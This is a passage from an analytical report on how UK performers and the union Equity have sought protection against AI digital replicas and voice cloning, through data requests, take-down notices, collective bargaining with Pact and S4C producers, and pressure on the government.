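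These requests have limits. A company's duty to disclose personal data does not by itself require it to hand over the voice model, and the company may dispute whether the model counts as personal data. A company with a general AI system may reply that it cannot identify one performer's recordings among the data it scraped. If the company ignores the request or gives an inadequate answer, the performer can complain to the data protection regulator or go to court.

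Lewis Silkin pointed out that performers can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse while it has a lawful reason to keep a recording, such as delivering the course the performer agreed to narrate. The company would have more difficulty justifying keeping a clone that the contract never mentioned. Equity has since built a mass campaign around access requests.

### What a take-down notice can achieve

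If a stranger copies the £500 narration from the company's website and uploads it elsewhere, the actor has no contract to enforce against the stranger or the site. Equity has a take-down notice for this situation.

Under regulation 19 of the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, a site that hosts other people's uploads is generally not liable for damages over unlawful material it does not know about. Once it knows, it must remove the material promptly to keep that protection. A notice gives the site this knowledge by identifying where the material is, which right it infringes and why the use is unauthorised.

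The notice therefore has to be based on a legal right. An actor who still holds their performers' rights has a strong complaint about a copied audiobook, but one who has assigned those rights to the publisher may need the publisher to complain instead. The claim is much weaker if the upload is a clone of the actor's voice reading a different book.

Ministers had told Parliament that performers could control reproductions of their performances "regardless of the technology used". Lewis Silkin called this "something of a red herring" where deepfakes were concerned. A cloned performer may have to rely on data protection law instead, or ask the platform to apply its impersonation rules.

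This legal gap explains why Equity was still campaigning three years after it published the notice. In a letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), the union said of digital replicas, "Currently, there are no protections in place," a claim that overlooks data protection law.

### How much performers use the toolkit

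Budd told MPs in December 2024 that members had been using the toolkit to assert their rights under data protection and intellectual property law. He gave no figures or examples. Equity does not appear to have published how many members have used the template contract, how many clients have accepted it or how many take-down notices have worked.

Lewis Silkin's article shows that lawyers were telling brands about the toolkit within weeks of its launch. This is evidence that companies that hire performers knew about it, but not that any of them signed Equity's terms. The templates probably matter most in audio, games and advertising, because the collective AI terms Creamer reported are for film and television.

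Two years after the launch, Pavis and Lees called for a ban on exploitative clauses that transfer rights over a person's likeness or data. Unlike a voluntary template, such a ban could help the actor with the £500 offer even if the company refused to change its contract.

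## How far have producers and the government accepted these demands?

By early December 2026, UK film and television producers had offered performers consent, payment and some control over digital replicas, but no explicit protection against AI training on their recordings. Equity's vote on the offer closed at noon on 30 November, but the union does not appear to have announced the result, so these terms are still only an offer. The government no longer preferred an opt-out system for AI training and had promised to consult on replicas, but it had not proposed a new right.

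### Stalled talks and a ballot

The agreements between Equity and Pact, the trade body of UK film and television producers, dated from 2021 and had no AI clauses. Budd had hoped for AI terms early in 2025, but by that December the two sides had talked for 18 months without reaching an agreement, according to *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*, an automated news digest from Particle.news.

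Equity then asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. The ballot closed on 18 December 2025 with a turnout of 75.1%, and 99.6% of voters said they were prepared to refuse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The trade publication IBC reported that 7,732 people were eligible to vote, all of whom had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021. On those figures, about 5,800 people voted and roughly two dozen said no.

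The ballot is much better evidence than the 430 responses to the 2021–22 survey, because the union balloted a defined group and three-quarters of it responded. Equity's 2026 member survey was also a weaker test of commitment, because members risked nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, whereas a performer who refuses a scan could lose a job. However, the ballot covered less than a sixth of the union and excluded voice artists who worked only in games.

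The ballot was indicative, so it tested members' opinion but did not authorise industrial action or, as Televisual noted, give them legal protection for it. A performer who refused a scan required by their contract could have breached that contract, and Equity could have faced a claim for encouraging the refusal. For legal protection, the union needed a statutory ballot, which at the time required at least half of the eligible members to vote. The indicative turnout suggested that Equity could meet that requirement, which made its threat of industrial action credible.

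Refusing to be scanned puts less pressure on producers than a strike, because filming can continue. According to Particle.news's summary, Pact responded that most productions do not scan their cast and that scanning had long supported special effects. If so, a refusal would have affected relatively few productions, though probably some of the most expensive. It would not have stopped a producer from building a replica from ordinary footage.

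Pact made a better offer on AI within weeks of the ballot, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Equity acknowledged progress but said it would move to a statutory ballot if the final terms fell short. The earlier ballot probably helped, although the union had already planned to resume talks in January.

Fleming announced the ballot result and is the only person from the union whom Creamer quotes on the eventual offer. Budd had explained the union's aims to MPs, and his job includes negotiating agreements, but neither fact shows which terms, if any, he won.

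### The agreement for S4C

Equity got its first AI terms of this round in Wales. In June 2026 its members voted unanimously to approve an agreement covering productions for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. The Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reports that the union negotiated it with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru, the trade body for independent television producers in Wales. The agreement lasts until the end of 2027.

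The contract for S4C productions requires producers to get a performer's informed consent before digitally recreating or reusing a performance, according to EconoTimes. Performers' rights may already apply to reuse but probably not to recreation, so the contract supplies a consent rule that the 1988 Act lacks.

The S4C agreement binds only producers working for that broadcaster, so its direct effect is small. Five months later, Equity described the Pact terms as the first collective AI protections in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). The Pact terms may be the first to cover film or to apply across the UK, but S4C's came earlier.

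### What Pact offered in November 2026

Equity put Pact's offer to almost 8,000 members on 16 November and recommended that they accept it. The agreement would run from January 2027 to 31 December 2029. In its public summary, Equity confirms that the agreement protects performers' digital likenesses but leaves out the detailed terms, which the Guardian reported and EconoTimes relayed.

Producers would need a performer's permission for each project in which they used a digital replica. That would rule out the unlimited reuse that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland accused the American studios of seeking in 2023. It would also make consent better informed, because the performer would know what the project was before deciding. How specific the consent is would depend on what counts as a project, which the published accounts do not define. Permission for a drama that runs for eight series would be much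 less specific than permission for one film.

Producers would also have to pay when they used a replica. This accepts Budd's principle on pay, but without a published rate it is impossible to say whether the payment would be fair. Producers would have a reason to choose the replica if it cost much less than bringing the performer back.

The rest of the pay offer would raise minimum fees over three years by 24.1% for films with budgets above £50 million, by 13.5% for those between £30 million and £50 million, and by 9% for television. Higher fees help performers, but they also increase what producers save by using a replica unless the replica payment rises with them. The offer would also cut the period of television use covered by the agreement from 15 years to 10, which Equity said would bring secondary payments sooner. That would strengthen performers' income from recorded work, which Budd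 told MPs a replica could cut off.

Control is the weakest part of the offer on replicas. Producers would have to limit access to people with a legitimate business need, which should reduce leaks and casual copying. But this rule would not give performers a say over what their replicas do in a project they had approved.

Producers would also not have to destroy the replica afterwards. Inquisitr, citing Deadline, reported that Equity had failed to obtain contractual safeguards on "digital replica deletion". A producer could apparently keep a replica after a film's release and ask for permission only when it wanted to use it again. The performer would then have to trust whoever held the file, including any company that later bought the producer. The performer could still ask for erasure under data protection law, but the company might contest the request.

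During a strike, producers could not use a replica where the performer's consent was required. This gives performers some control and protects their bargaining power, since a strike has less force if the producer can finish an episode with replicas of the strikers. But if the full agreement lets producers make some digital alterations without consent, they may be able to keep making them during a strike.

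### No explicit protection over AI training

Equity had asked for informed consent before anyone used performances to train AI systems, but it told members that the offer contained no explicit protection of this kind, according to the Guardian's report as relayed by EconoTimes. This is the offer's main omission. Producers were willing to ask permission before imitating a particular performer, but they did not make the same promise about training.

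A producer could follow every replica term and still license its back catalogue to an AI developer. The developer's model might then generate characters who resemble none of the cast, so the rules on permission and payment for replicas would not apply to them. The offer therefore does little about displacement, the harm Budd put first.

The agreement's silence on training is not permission to train. But an explicit clause could have settled the question for everyone the agreement covered. Without one, performers would have to argue over the wording of old contracts, and Equity may have to rely for longer on its February 2025 threat of legal action.

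Pact has not publicly explained why it would not go further. One likely reason is that producers can now sell their catalogues to AI developers, and Pact may not have wanted to restrict those sales before the government settled the law. If members accepted the offer, the next scheduled chance to negotiate a training clause would be for terms starting in 2030.

### How the offer compares with the American contract

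In the United States, SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new film and television contract on 4 June 2026. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42% voted in favour. Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) puts turnout at only about 19% of eligible members. The contract runs until 30 June 2030, six months longer than Pact's offer.

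Equity used this contract as the standard for its own demands. According to the law firm Wiggin, it said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections". In a statement carried by The Canary (2026), the union called on Pact and the streaming companies to propose a package that met the American standard. It also wanted royalties equivalent to the American ones wherever its own agreements did not already match them.

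The two sets of terms overlap on data security and strikes. The American contract forbids producers from using a performer's replica to replace them during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. The contract also requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for scanning someone to make a replica, so they must justify collecting the data before any question of access to it arises.

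Wiggin lists two further American protections. Producers need consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, and the contract explicitly covers "no-scan" replicas, which producers can make without scanning the performer. Equity's threatened boycott of scanning could not have prevented no-scan replicas. Pact's rule on permission for each project may cover both cases, but the published accounts of the offer mention neither.

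The American contract's terms on synthetic performers include a commitment to "strongly favouring human performances", according to The Canary. Producers can still use synthetic performers where they would bring "significant additional value", a test open to argument. Pact's offer includes safeguards that "prioritise human creativity", in the words Creamer quotes. People outside the talks can't tell whether that phrase imposes a comparable duty without seeing the contract language.

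Fleming told Creamer that Equity had achieved "the best AI provisions in the business". He was recommending the offer to voters at the time, and the published terms do not show that the offer matches the American contract.

### Performers outside the offer

The Pact offer covers featured artists and stunt performers. It therefore appears not to cover supporting artists, although Budd told MPs that they and audio artists faced the most displacement.

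Neither the S4C terms nor the Pact offer covers video games or audio, where the union had almost no collective agreements when Budd gave his evidence. An actor could gain a contractual right to refuse a replica in a television drama but lack it when voicing the same character in a game.

### Data requests and Tilly Norwood

Equity has looked for other ways to pressure companies it has no agreement with. In October 2025 Fleming threatened to coordinate subject access requests from large numbers of members at once. Companies must respond to each request, so the campaign could impose costs as well as uncover information. Fleming hoped this would encourage the companies to negotiate collective deals.

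The union was then supporting Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor who believed that the makers of the synthetic character Tilly Norwood had used her image to create it. The production company, Particle6, replied that it had developed the character from scratch and had not used Monroe's image, likeness or performance.

No public evidence settles the dispute. A resemblance cannot prove copying, because a system trained on many faces can by chance produce one that looks like a particular person. A data request might help if the company had kept photographs of Monroe, but it would reveal much less if the company had used another developer's model, since the company might not know whose pictures that model was trained on. Personality rights might let an actor in this position bring a claim without proving copying, but a court would still have to decide how close the resemblance had to be.

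### The open letter to Lisa Nandy

The press reported Equity's open letter to the Culture Secretary on 30 November 2026, the day the Pact vote closed. The signatories ask for everyone to have rights over their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness". Fleming and the union's president, Lynda Rooke, are listed first, and other signatories include Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Judi Dench.

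Megaphone UK, which hosts the letter as a petition, recorded 5,000 signatures by 25 November. Five days later the total had passed 6,000, according to *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026). The petition is open to "supporters" as well as members, so the total does not measure opinion among performers.

Equity's accompanying plan is more precise than the letter. According to Inquisitr, it would give professional performers a property right that lets them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution.

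Separating the personal right from the property right improves on Guernsey's law, because a performer who licensed their likeness could keep the personal right to object to abuse. But unless Parliament restricted transfers of the property right, studios and platforms could still acquire it, as Pavis warned.

The letter links performers' lost work to sexualised videos of women and deepfakes of politicians. That gives more people a reason to support it, but the harms may need different laws. UK law already prohibits making or sharing fake intimate images without permission, so personality rights would more clearly fill a gap for commercial replicas. John Enser of the law firm CMS, quoted by Inquisitr, said performers had "no direct protections" against replicas. He said anyone who made a deepfake from an actor's voice had "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but those rights might belong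 to a studio.

### What the government has decided

Ministers have moved furthest on the training opt-out, which Budd had urged them to abandon. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that they consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025, and on 18 March 2026 published the report that Parliament had required by law. The opt-out was no longer the government's preferred option.

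Much of the creative industries had asked for the same thing, and nothing shows that Budd's evidence changed the decision. The victory is also only partial, because dropping a preference does not oblige anyone to ask a performer for consent. Seven months later, the government had still not said how it would regulate training instead.

The UK government accepts much of Budd's account of the problems with digital replicas, which had their own section in its March report. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a summary by the law firm RPC, says the government recognised that intellectual property law gives people limited control over their image, voice or style. The March report also said that authorised replicas could lower producers' costs and create income for performers, while unauthorised ones could take away work and earnings. The government committed to exploring options but did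 not promise personality rights.

The government's consultation on digital replicas is behind schedule. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the government, in its reply to a House of Lords committee, said it would launch the consultation in summer 2026. On 1 September it was still promising to consult, days after a group of actors had called for legislation against voice cloning, according to *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026).

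Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the renamed Commons committee that had heard Budd's evidence, wrote to the creative industries minister on 13 October. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when the consultation would start. She also asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright, because a government reorganisation had left this unclear.

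In response to coverage of Equity's letter, Nandy's department said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation". According to Inquisitr, the department said the consultation would begin before the end of the year. Inquisitr could not establish whether Nandy had replied to the union directly. The statement leaves open whether performers would get a right they could license, only a right to object, or neither.

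Ministers have been quicker to act on abusive images. Nandy had already pledged to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", and Equity (2026) used that pledge to press for personality rights. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) sought views on protecting women and girls from new forms of online abuse. Stronger laws against image abuse could help performers depicted in sexualised deepfakes, but would not help a voice artist whose voice is cloned for advertisements.
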